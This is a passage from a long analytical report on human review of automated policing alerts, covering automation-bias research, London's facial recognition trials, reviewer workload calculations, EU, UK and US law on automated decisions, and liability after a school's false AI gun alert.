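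If the agency wanted people to work with the software, it would have to test them together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the job. It would publish the results and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

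### Where the argument is too strong

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent in studies that gave experts a task from their own work. The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so its counts are approximate, but the pattern is clear enough to matter for police reviewers, who are also doing tasks from their own work.

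One of Green's own sources describes an exception. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Green acknowledges that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) evaluated the algorithm and found that staff overrode many of its errors.

His explanation also fits predictions better than pictures. Nobody can tell by looking at a defendant whether he will reoffend, so a judge has no easy way to catch a bad score, but a reviewer looking at a clear photograph of a clarinet can see that it isn't a rifle. The reviewer may be much better at this than the software, which is useful because it can monitor continuously without lapses, not because it has better judgement.

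The default in Green's proposal needs justification too. When the need for discretion and the quality of the algorithm support different choices, he would leave the decision to people until research showed that the algorithm helped. But people make mistakes without algorithms, and waiting does harm if they would have decided better with one. A city council may also approve a bad system because it is popular.

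These objections do more to weaken his claim that people cannot do the job than to weaken his remedy. If some reviewers catch most errors and others catch hardly any, an agency has even more reason to find out how well its own reviewers perform before armed officers depend on them.

### Following the advice one already agrees with

In one of the more realistic experiments, *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) presented 124 Dutch police officers with up to three crimes each: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. To help seal off the area, the officers chose between two places to wait for the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one.

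The researchers had already asked other officers what they would expect. Cash machine robbers, for example, almost always escape by motorway in a fast car, so a position near the motorway matched professional judgement and the alternative did not. The experiment randomly assigned which position the system recommended and whether it gave a reason, and produced 294 usable decisions.

Officers' trust averaged about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 when a recommendation matched their professional judgement and 4.9 when it contradicted it, a statistically significant difference. Giving a reason for the recommendation did not significantly change their trust. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

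Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are more prone to confirmation bias than to automation bias, and at one point say that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought. The second claim is too strong, because officers rated their trust in contradictory advice at 4.9, which is above the middle of the scale and only a little below their trust in confirming advice. Since neither position was the correct answer, the experiment shows only that officers' expectations affect how they treat a machine's advice, and cannot show whether they catch its mistakes.

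An officer's expectations might come from experience or from prejudice. Selten and colleagues cite a study in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to judge teachers with the help of a prediction. The study found no general automation bias, but it did find what researchers call selective adherence. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

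A human reviewer can make the results of fair software unfair by dismissing a larger share of the false alerts about one group than about another. Suppose a detector sends 100 false alerts, 50 about each of two groups, and the reviewer dismisses 90 per cent of those about the first group and 70 per cent of those about the second. That leaves 5 false alerts about the first group and 15 about the second. The reviewer has removed 80 per cent of the errors, but people in the second group are now three times as likely as those in the first to be approached by the police by mistake.

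Experience with a system probably affects whether people trust it too much or too little. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly where people have long used highly reliable systems, and the officers in their study were seeing a new one. A reviewer whose gunshot or violence alerts are nearly all false is more likely to start dismissing every alert than to trust them too much. England's motorway cameras were wrong about once in 2,300 activations, and people tend to stop checking systems that are this reliable.

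### Facial recognition in London

Reviewers in London deferred, at least at first, to facial recognition software that was usually wrong. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, observed six trials of live facial recognition in Stratford, Soho and Romford. Software compared the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist and gave each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.55 or more produced an alert. Officers in a control room, often a van, then compared the two pictures and decided whether they probably showed the same person. If so, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street.

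| What happened to the match | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected it | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

The officers were supposed to accept a match only if it was more likely right than wrong, but only 8 of the 22 people they stopped (36 per cent) were on the watchlist. Green says they judged matches correct at three times the true rate, since they accepted 62 per cent of all matches and only 19 per cent proved correct. That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody checked the identities of the people in the 16 rejected matches or the four who disappeared. The same problem affects the claim in Thompson (2019), *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, that the system was 81 per cent inaccurate. The Metropolitan Police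 attacked the findings when they were published.

Officers could reject matches from the start, but they accepted the first seven in the analysis and stopped all seven people, six of whom had been misidentified. They first rejected a match midway through the third trial, because the watchlist photograph showed a much older woman. From then on they rejected 16 of 35 matches, and 7 of the 15 people they stopped were correctly identified. The watchlists and locations also changed between trials, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

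The officers' briefings may have contributed to this. Officers heard that human judgement was critical, but at an early trial they also heard that the technology was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

A stricter threshold would have done better than the reviewers. Fussey and Murray list the scores from the four trials in Soho and Romford. Officers made six stops on matches scoring 0.61 or higher, and all six people were on the watchlist. They made 11 stops on lower scores, and only two were correct. Raising the threshold to 0.61 would have prevented nine mistaken stops, but also two correct ones. A good threshold is easy to choose after seeing the results, and 17 stops is a very small sample. Still, this supports Green's advice to improve a poor algorithm before relying on people to overrule it.

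In Romford, the reviewers also did not always decide who was stopped. Officers on the street had handheld devices that received alerts at the same time as the control room and showed additional matches below the threshold. On the last day, it was street officers who decided to stop someone at least five times. Three of those stops were mistakes based on matches that the control room had discarded. The control room had also dismissed one of the two correct matches.

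Fussey and Murray call the general attitude a "presumption to intervene". When officers in the van disagreed about a match, it became the practice to stop the person. Sometimes they radioed a description while they were still deciding, to avoid losing someone in the crowd. Each time, the officers who heard it in effect took it as an instruction and tried to stop the person.

These trials are too old to show how accurate the Metropolitan Police's matches are now. The force has since rapidly expanded its use of facial recognition, and a Green Party member called for an immediate pause in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). To judge whether officers now really review the matches, one would need to know how many matches they reject and how many of the people they stop were misidentified. A low number of mistaken stops per thousand faces scanned would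 mostly reflect the accuracy of the software.

### One reviewer and a thousand false alerts

Even a conscientious reviewer can check alerts badly if the queue is long enough. The invented city in the discussion of violence detection received 1,000 false alerts and 9 true ones a day. At 30 seconds each, one reviewer would need 8.4 hours without a break to check them all, which is longer than a normal shift.

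The table compares three reviewers, whose error rates are also invented. The careful reviewer passes on 5 per cent of the false alerts and 90 per cent of the true ones. The deferential reviewer passes on the same share of true alerts but 30 per cent of the false ones. The dismissive reviewer passes on 1 per cent of the false alerts and 40 per cent of the true ones.

| Reviewer | False alerts passed on | True alerts passed on | Share that are true |
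|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Careful | 50 | 8.1 | 14% |
| Deferential | 300 | 8.1 | 2.6% |
| Dismissive | 10 | 3.6 | 26% |

The careful reviewer cuts dispatches from 1,009 a day to about 58 and loses only about one true alert a day. That is a large benefit, though six out of seven trips would still be for false alerts. The deferential reviewer rejects 70 per cent of the false alerts but still sends officers on about 308 trips a day for the same eight assaults.

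The dismissive reviewer has the best percentage in the last column but misses more than half of the assaults. A police force that judged reviewers only by the share of their dispatches that were justified would therefore reward the wrong person. It also has to count the true alerts that reviewers reject, which are harder to find because nobody goes to the scene to check.

Alerts arrive unevenly. If 1,009 alerts were spread evenly over 24 hours, one would arrive every 86 seconds, and a reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each could keep up easily. If the rate triples on a Saturday night, one arrives about every 29 seconds. The reviewer must then check less carefully or let the queue grow until the rush ends, and an alert about a fight is of little use after 20 minutes in a queue.

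A second check helps a great deal if it brings new evidence. Suppose someone rings a shop on the square about each of the careful reviewer's 58 alerts, and the call also removes 95 per cent of the false alerts and keeps 90 per cent of the true ones. About 2.5 false alerts and 7.3 true ones remain, so the share that are true rises from about 14 per cent to roughly 75 per cent. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A second look at the same blurred picture could leave the share close to 14 per cent.

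### What a real check needs

Seven conditions follow from these cases and calculations. The experimental support for them is uneven.

| Condition | Support |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Mostly arithmetic and cases; experiments support a related step, making one's own judgement first |
| Enough time | Studies suggest that time pressure increases over-reliance |
| Training | Research shows that it reduces automation bias but does not remove it |
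| Authority to refuse | A check is impossible without it, but judges who have it often use it badly |
| A bearable workload | Indirect: people correct fewer errors when correcting takes more effort |
| Test alerts | None of the experiments described here tested them |
| A cancellation that reaches everyone | Cases only, including Kenwood |

Even without a second camera, a reviewer can judge with some independence from the software. Green cites experiments in which people got better results by making a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. For facial recognition, a reviewer could look at two pictures without the similarity score and say whether they match. This is harder for gun alerts, because the reviewer knows that the software flagged a gun in every picture sent for review. A supervisor could mix in pictures that the software had not flagged, so that "no gun" was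 sometimes the expected answer, but each one would add to the queue.

A reviewer's authority to reject an alert is of limited use if rejecting takes more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If a reviewer can approve a gun alert with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the form will increase the number of false alerts that get through. Allegheny County and some other agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overriding an algorithm. That may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the algorithm easier than overriding it. A fairer design would require the same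 effort for either answer.

Accountability can also help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which people who had to answer to others for their decisions showed less automation bias. But if reviewers expect blame only when they miss a gun, and not when a false alarm leads armed officers to frighten a family, accountability will push them to pass on every alert.

Agencies turn to training most readily, but it does not replace the other conditions. Automation bias has persisted even after researchers trained people and told them to verify the machine's output. Training also does not reduce a tired reviewer's workload. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to stay aware of the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) objects that the bias also arises from the design of the system and the organisation using it.

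They also point out that it is hard to prove that the bias has affected a decision, partly because the right answer is often unknown. Test alerts avoid this problem. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. Over a few weeks, a police force could similarly slip in 100 old alerts it knows to be false and 20 staged ones that show a real incident. The careful reviewer from the table would pass on about 5 of the false alerts and 18 of the staged ones. The deferential reviewer would pass on about 30 false alerts and 18 staged ones, and the dismissive reviewer one false alert and 8 staged ones. The 120 tests would take an hour to review.

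The test software would have to intercept every test alert that a reviewer passed on, since a staged gun must never lead to a real dispatch. For the same reason, the force should test its cancellations separately, on a day when everyone knows about the exercise. It could send an alert to everyone on the normal list, cancel it two minutes later, and ask each person, including the dispatcher and the officers in their cars, what they now believe is happening. Testing only whether reviewers can recognise a gun would not have revealed the failure at Kenwood, because the reviewers there would have passed. In Romford, officers on the street stopped four people whose matches the control room rejected.

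## What the law lets a machine decide

EU law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so whether a police action is lawful can depend on whether a person really checked the alert. The US Constitution has no separate category for such decisions. American courts ask whether the officer had enough reason to stop somebody, and a machine's output can be part of that reason. Britain inherited the European rule and relaxed it in 2025.

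### When a decision is "solely automated"

The main European rule on automated police decisions is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It requires member states to prohibit any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them. The only exception is when EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights, at least by letting them obtain human intervention from the authority responsible.

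The directive therefore allows automatic speeding fines. For software to issue a €60 fine without human review, the country would need a law that authorised this and gave the driver a way to reach a person. If the issuing authority falls outside the directive, the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, may apply instead, and its Article 22 contains a similar restriction.

That minimum safeguard suits a fine much better than an armed stop, because a teenager kneeling at gunpoint cannot usefully ask the authority to reconsider the alert. The directive does not require a human to intervene before the authority acts, but it lets member states adopt stronger protections, as Berlin has done by forbidding video software to trigger official action automatically.

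The directive doesn't define "solely", but two rulings on related EU laws make it risky for an authority to rely on a clerk who approves everything.

### When a score counts as a decision

A German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It gave her the score and a rough account of how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. If that was right, she couldn't get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA had no duty to explain the score, though it could, and the lender, which might have a duty to explain its decision, didn't know how the score worked.

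The resulting judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR has three conditions, and the Court found that the score met all of them:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
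2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Software had calculated the score.
3. It must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The Court worried that companies would otherwise escape the rule by splitting a decision in two and calling the automated half "preparatory". By its reasoning, the score is still a decision even when a bank employee signs the refusal letter.

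The law is less clear when people follow a score often but not in almost every case. Durham's custody officers frequently followed their risk tool. If they had followed it in 98 per cent of cases, its label would look much like SCHUFA's score, but it probably would not if they had followed it in 70 per cent after reading each suspect's file. A court would also need evidence of whether the officers agreed with the tool or simply deferred to it, such as how long they spent on each case and what they did when the tool was plainly wrong.

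### When a person must check every match

The second ruling is closer to policing. Under an EU law on air travel, airlines send passengers' booking data to a national unit, whose software compares it with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Adensamer and Klausner report that Austria had recorded nearly 24 million entries by 2019, although the collection did not cover every airline in its first eight months. According to the campaign group EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, five in six of the people the software flags are innocent.

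In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the EU's system for automated screening of air passenger data but interpreted the law strictly. The national unit that runs the screening must review every match individually, "by non-automated means", before it passes anything to the police. It must not pass on a match if the review finds no grounds for reasonable suspicion, or if the unit has reason to think the result is discriminatory. Its staff need clear and objective criteria for the review, and the unit must keep records so that others can check whether its work was lawful.

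The police cannot rely on an automated result alone to make a decision that seriously harms someone, and where the software and the human reviewer disagree, they must prefer the reviewer's judgement. In London's facial recognition trials, officers on the street in Romford instead stopped people whose matches the control room had rejected.

The Court also barred the unit from using machine learning that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). A similar rule would probably prohibit a violence detector that retrained itself overnight on the alerts operators had dismissed, but it might allow one that developers trained once, tested and then left unchanged.

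This ruling does not automatically apply to street cameras, because the air-travel law expressly requires an individual review and the Law Enforcement Directive does not. The judges also did not say how many false matches would make a system disproportionate, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. But their reasoning is hard to limit to airports, because they held that with so many false matches, the system's suitability for its purpose essentially depended on the human check. If every air-travel match needs a review when about one in six is right, it is difficult to see why alerts on Hamburg's Hansaplatz, where about one in a hundred was relevant, should need less.

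### If every alert sends a patrol car

If a European city copied Chicago's old rule and sent officers to every alert, the two rulings would apply only by analogy, because neither concerned police dispatch. How they would apply seems to depend on the sensor.

| System | Information about an identifiable person? | Who judges before the police act? | Would Article 11 restrict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
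| Automatic speeding fine | Yes, through the number plate | Nobody | Yes, so a law must authorise it |
| Gunshot microphones with mandatory dispatch | Usually not | A company employee | Probably not |
| Gun-detection camera with mandatory dispatch and no reviewer | Yes, if the picture shows who it is | Nobody, until officers arrive | Quite possibly |
| The same camera with a reviewer who often rejects alerts | Yes | The reviewer | Probably not |

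Article 11 protects a "data subject", a person whom the information identifies or could identify. A recording of a bang at a street corner normally identifies nobody. The people who meet the officers a few minutes later were not in the data, so a rule about personal data gives them little protection, even if the city no longer has an employee listen to the recordings.

A gun-detection camera is different because it picks out a particular person. A dispatcher who sends officers after every alert adds no more judgement than a bank employee who refuses everyone with a low score. The city's best defence would be that officers look for themselves when they arrive, so the alert decides only where a car goes. That defence would be good if officers usually watched for a moment and left, but poor if they handcuffed the person in the picture almost every time, because the alert would then have what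 the Court called a "determining role". To find out which was happening, a city would have to record what officers did after each alert.

Article 7 of the directive would be more useful in a case like Kenwood High School's, had it happened in Europe. It requires police to take all reasonable steps not to pass on inaccurate or outdated personal data. As far as possible, they must include what the recipient needs to judge how reliable and current the data is. If they have sent incorrect data, they must notify the recipient "without delay". At Kenwood, neither the doubt about the weapon nor the cancellation reached the officers in their cars.

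Article 7 would not cover a school's own messages, which would fall under the GDPR because a school is not a police authority. The duty to notify "the recipient" also works badly once people forward screenshots, because the original sender may not know who has one. Still, a police force bound by Article 7 would have good reason to send a live link.

### What the AI Act requires of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves, and covers a different set of them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. Software that recognises a phone in a driver's hand does this, but a program that subtracts the speed limit from a car's speed hardly does. Article 11 of the directive can apply to either.

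The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and an annex to the Act lists many of them by use. The list includes AI that classifies emergency calls and AI that dispatches emergency services, including the police, or sets their priority. It also includes safety components used in managing road traffic, and systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features.

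The list does not name gun detectors or fight detectors. A detector that dispatches officers, or decides how urgently they should go, would fall under the entry on emergency services, but one that only opens a window on an operator's screen might not. This distinction is reasonable because false alerts become dangerous when they lead to dispatch, but it gives suppliers a reason to understate what their products do. The Act partly anticipates this by defining a system's intended purpose to include uses described in the supplier's sales materials. A company that advertises faster police responses would find it harder to claim that its product only informs operators.

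A fight detector might also count as emotion recognition, another category on the list, if it infers from someone's movements that they intend violence. Software that only reports punches already thrown is less likely to fall into that category.

In traffic management, the legal treatment of an AI system now depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that a component has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only to improve performance or efficiency does not have one. AI that detects stopped vehicles so that an operator can close the lane would clearly qualify. AI that retimes traffic lights to shorten queues might not qualify by its purpose, but the definition separately covers components whose failure would endanger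 people. If independent circuits prevent conflicting green lights, the supplier could argue that a failure of the AI would cause only delay.

A high-risk system must allow effective human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias.

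The Act gives that duty to the supplier alone. The police force using the system must assign people with the necessary skills, but it also decides how many alerts a reviewer handles in a night and whether to penalise anyone for rejecting one.

The 2026 amendment also softened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding. The amendment also widened the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Organisations that use high-risk systems can now rely on this basis where strictly necessary, as suppliers already could. A European force could therefore have firmer legal ground for checking whether its detector makes more mistakes about some ethnic groups than others.

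For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The reason, according to a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences. In the London trials, officers tended to stop a person when they disagreed about the match. The two-person rule would have prevented those stops.

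A second officer adds little if the same poor photograph misleads both, but the requirement to verify separately should at least stop one officer from simply agreeing with the other.

But *Article 14* lifts the requirement for a two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the users most likely to detain somebody because of a match. The exception applies only where a law provides for it, and a police force searching for an abducted child may have a good reason not to wait for a second officer, but a narrower exception for emergencies would have covered that case. The two-person check also does not cover gun alerts, although a mistaken alert can bring armed officers to a school.

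Few of these duties apply yet. Those for the high-risk systems in the annex were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

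The EU's stated reason was that technical standards and national supervision were not ready. This is understandable, because a supplier can hardly prove that it meets an unwritten standard. The Law Enforcement Directive continues to apply in the meantime.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain wrote the directive's restriction into Part 3 of its Data Protection Act 2018. The data protection regulator, the ICO, explains in *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* that this rule barred the police from taking a significant decision by solely automated means unless the law required or authorised it. The ICO has put this guidance under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025.

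Under the new Act, a police force no longer needs a specific law to authorise significant automated decisions, so long as it provides safeguards. It must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone, remain more tightly restricted and generally need the person's explicit consent or legal authority.

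A force is exempt from the safeguards where they would, for example, obstruct an investigation or endanger public security. It must then have a person reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and that person's involvement must be meaningful. This arrangement makes sense for a secret fraud inquiry but is little help to someone officers have already stopped in the street.

The British text is clearer than the European one about what counts as a solely automated decision. It treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so approval by a clerk who approves everything unread should not count as involvement. Ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful. These could give useful detail on the time and training reviewers need, or they could accept token checks as sufficient.

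Ministers brought the Act into force in stages. For ordinary speeding fines, the practical difference from EU law may be small, because a European country can authorise automatic fines too. The larger change is in who can approve a new kind of automated decision about suspects. Under the old rule, an existing or new law had to authorise it, and passing a new one would have meant a debate in Parliament. Now a police force can introduce it without such a law and offer people a way to complain. Drivers whom England's motorway cameras wrongly recorded would have gained little from a right to contest unless they had dashcam footage.

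### When American police may act on an alert

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. An officer needs reasonable suspicion to make a brief stop, meaning specific facts that suggest the particular person is involved in a crime. An arrest needs stronger evidence. Judges weigh all the facts together and do not set a percentage, so no court has ruled that an alert must be right a certain share of the time, such as one time in three.

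Police need no suspicion to send a patrol car to a street corner, because officers may drive wherever they like. American constitutional law therefore places almost no limits on Chicago's dispatch rule, and begins to matter only when officers stop somebody.

The closest precedent for a gun detector is *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), which concerned a tip from an anonymous caller rather than a machine. The caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one. The Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful. The caller had described the man accurately but gave the police no reason to believe the claim about the gun, and the Court refused to create an exception for firearms.

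An unverified alert from gun-detection software has some of the weakness of an anonymous call, because an officer cannot question the source. Unlike the call, it comes with a picture that the police can look at, and if the picture clearly shows a pistol, they have evidence of their own. Even a correct alert may not indicate a crime, because many states allow people to carry guns in public.

In the same judgment, the Supreme Court left open whether officials in places such as schools and airports could carry out protective searches on weaker information, so the case does not settle what officers could lawfully do at Kenwood.

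A gunshot alert gives officers a location, so they need something else to connect it to a person. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), police in Peoria, Illinois, stopped a car that was leaving the street where ShotSpotter had reported gunfire minutes earlier. A federal appeals court upheld the stop by two votes to one, relying on the alerts together with emergency calls, how little time had passed, the early hour and the absence of other cars. It did not hold that an alert was enough by itself. The dissenting judge thought even these facts did not justify stopping whoever happened to be driving away.

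Wisconsin's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *State v. Nimmer* (2022). Officers arrived about a minute after an alert and saw one man nearby, who walked faster when he noticed them and reached towards his side. Again, the alert was only part of the evidence. Neither case would support searching a dozen people found on the pavement ten minutes later.

A history of alerts is a weaker basis for a stop. Under *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), being in a high-crime area does not justify a stop by itself, but it can contribute to reasonable suspicion. Some Chicago officers cited frequent alerts as a contributing factor of this kind, so a defence lawyer has reason to ask how many of those alerts had led to evidence of a shooting.

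The law on number-plate checks is more definite. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy checked a pickup truck's plate and learned that the owner's driving licence had been revoked. He stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that he could infer that the owner was driving, as long as he had no information to the contrary. He could not have inferred this if he had known that the owner was a man in his sixties and seen that the driver was a woman in her twenties.

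The deputy in that case had checked one plate. An automatic reader can check thousands in a shift, so police can draw the same inference far more often. It also introduces a new kind of error, because it may misread a plate. In *Glover*, the Court assumed that the officer had the right plate and did not address misreadings by a machine.

*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) arose after a plate reader misread one digit of the plate on Denise Green's Lexus and matched it to a stolen truck. The officers operating the reader radioed the match, and a sergeant who saw her car ordered a stop. Several officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her before anyone compared her plate with the one on the stolen list.

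A lower court had ruled for the city without a trial. The federal appeals court reversed that decision because a jury could find that the stop, the handcuffs and the guns were all unreasonable, but it did not find the city liable. The city did not dispute that officers needed more than an unconfirmed match to justify a stop, so the court did not have to decide that question. The two sides disagreed over whether the sergeant could reasonably assume that the officers with the reader had already confirmed the match.

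They had not, and he had not asked. He could have read the plate himself in a few seconds, and even without the plate, he could have seen that he was following a car rather than the truck he was looking for.

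## Who answers when an automated response goes wrong

The San Francisco officers who stopped Denise Green over a misread number plate all worked for one police force. At Kenwood High School, a software company, a school system and a police department shared the work, and each had a defence for its part.

People harmed in this way may want an explanation of what the machine detected and why anyone acted on it. They may also want their record or the failed procedure corrected, compensation, or a sanction against whoever behaved badly.

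Getting one of these does not guarantee the others. Motorists wrongly fined in England were due refunds months before the government published a full account of the camera fault. A school system could dismiss a principal but still keep sending the confusing text messages that misled her.

Dividing the work among organisations makes explanation, correction, compensation and punishment harder to get. The vendor knows why its software flagged an image, but only the police know what the dispatcher told the officers. It may be nobody's job to correct a problem that arises between two organisations. In a claim for compensation, each defendant can blame somebody else's later decision. Punishment is harder because no single person's mistake may look serious enough to justify it.

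### What each organisation said about Kenwood

In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, an Omnilert spokesperson said the company's involvement ended when the alert was marked as resolved, and that the system "operated as designed". The schools superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program had done its job by prompting humans to take a look. Underhill (2025) reports in *Teen Handcuffed After AI Mistakes Doritos for Gun* that the police said their officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time".

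All three statements could be true, but a system can work as designed and still be badly designed. Rogers described a process in which someone verified the threat before emergency personnel received the information, though ten police employees received the Kenwood alert. According to the students' complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alert, before the district's reviewers had seen the picture.

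The organisations also disagree about what the software detected. The state's inspector general for education found that the perceived threat came from the position and angle of Taki Allen's hand, The Baltimore Banner reported, while Omnilert blamed the way light fell on the crisp packet and other problems with the image. Both explanations may be right, since a gun detector can learn from the hand around an object as well as from the object. Omnilert could test them by running the same version of the software on the picture twice, once with the packet covered and once with the hand covered. If the detection score fell sharply only when the packet was covered, Omnilert's explanation would be more plausible.

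Councilman Julian Jones called for a review, but the schools and police announced the resulting changes themselves, without mentioning an order from the county. Baltimore County Public Schools told administrators to take any concerns directly to one of two senior officials, and the police promised to remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. The inspector general later recommended that training be held twice a year and that staff open alerts in Omnilert's app, so that everyone would see them in the same format.

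The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators that November. It had also told investigators that it trained administrators before the system went live, but they could not verify this because it gave them no attendance logs. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, the principal had received no Omnilert training. If that is right, she needed training rather than "reminders".

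### What the lawsuit can settle

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. Their lawyers summarise the case in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. The students accuse the police of unlawful stops and searches, school officials of failing to put adequate procedures in place, and Omnilert of negligence. They want compensatory and punitive damages, and a court order stopping the county and its schools from using such systems without adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

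The claim therefore seeks compensation, sanction and correction. It might also produce an explanation, because American courts generally let each side demand documents and question witnesses before trial. But a settlement could end the case before much of that evidence became public.

Griffith (2026) reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* that the students also allege officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems too strong, since the district had a protocol and its safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes. A better criticism is that the protocol did not stop a police response that began outside it.

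Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, presents the case as a test of whether vendors are liable for false alarms. Omnilert has a reasonable defence, because nobody had been harmed when the district cancelled the alert, and the harm followed decisions by a principal and several police officers. The students can reply that the company should have expected that anyone who received a picture of an apparent gun might forward it.

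The students' lawyer also mentioned product liability, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. In product design claims, American courts often ask whether a safer design was practical. A live picture that displayed "cancelled" would be an obvious candidate for a safer design.

Omnilert's advertising may matter too. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes the company's claim that its software "distinguishes guns from inert objects such as cell phones" and so reduces false positives. Since the lawsuit, Omnilert has said it sends anything that could be a firearm for review. Both claims can be true of software with a low threshold, but a school board that had heard only the advertising would expect fewer mistakes. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County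 gets 12 false positives a day.

The Kansas City Defender reports that Omnilert holds a designation under the SAFETY Act, a federal law that limits the liability of companies selling approved anti-terrorism technology. That protection covers claims arising from an act of terrorism, so it probably does not cover claims over a bag of crisps mistaken for a gun.

Omnilert has apologised to the students and says it will respond in court. The district told TMZ that it still uses the software in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

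### The nearest person to blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes a common way of misplacing blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over the automated system, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them poorly prepared to fly by hand in an emergency.

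At Kenwood, the principal is the obvious person to hold responsible. Public Justice (2025), an advocacy group, contrasted the safety office, which followed protocol, with the principal, who contacted the school's police officer independently. Omnilert's statement that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled also implies that she was at fault. But the district had sent her an unreviewed alert, apparently without training her, and the cancellation was easy to miss on her phone.

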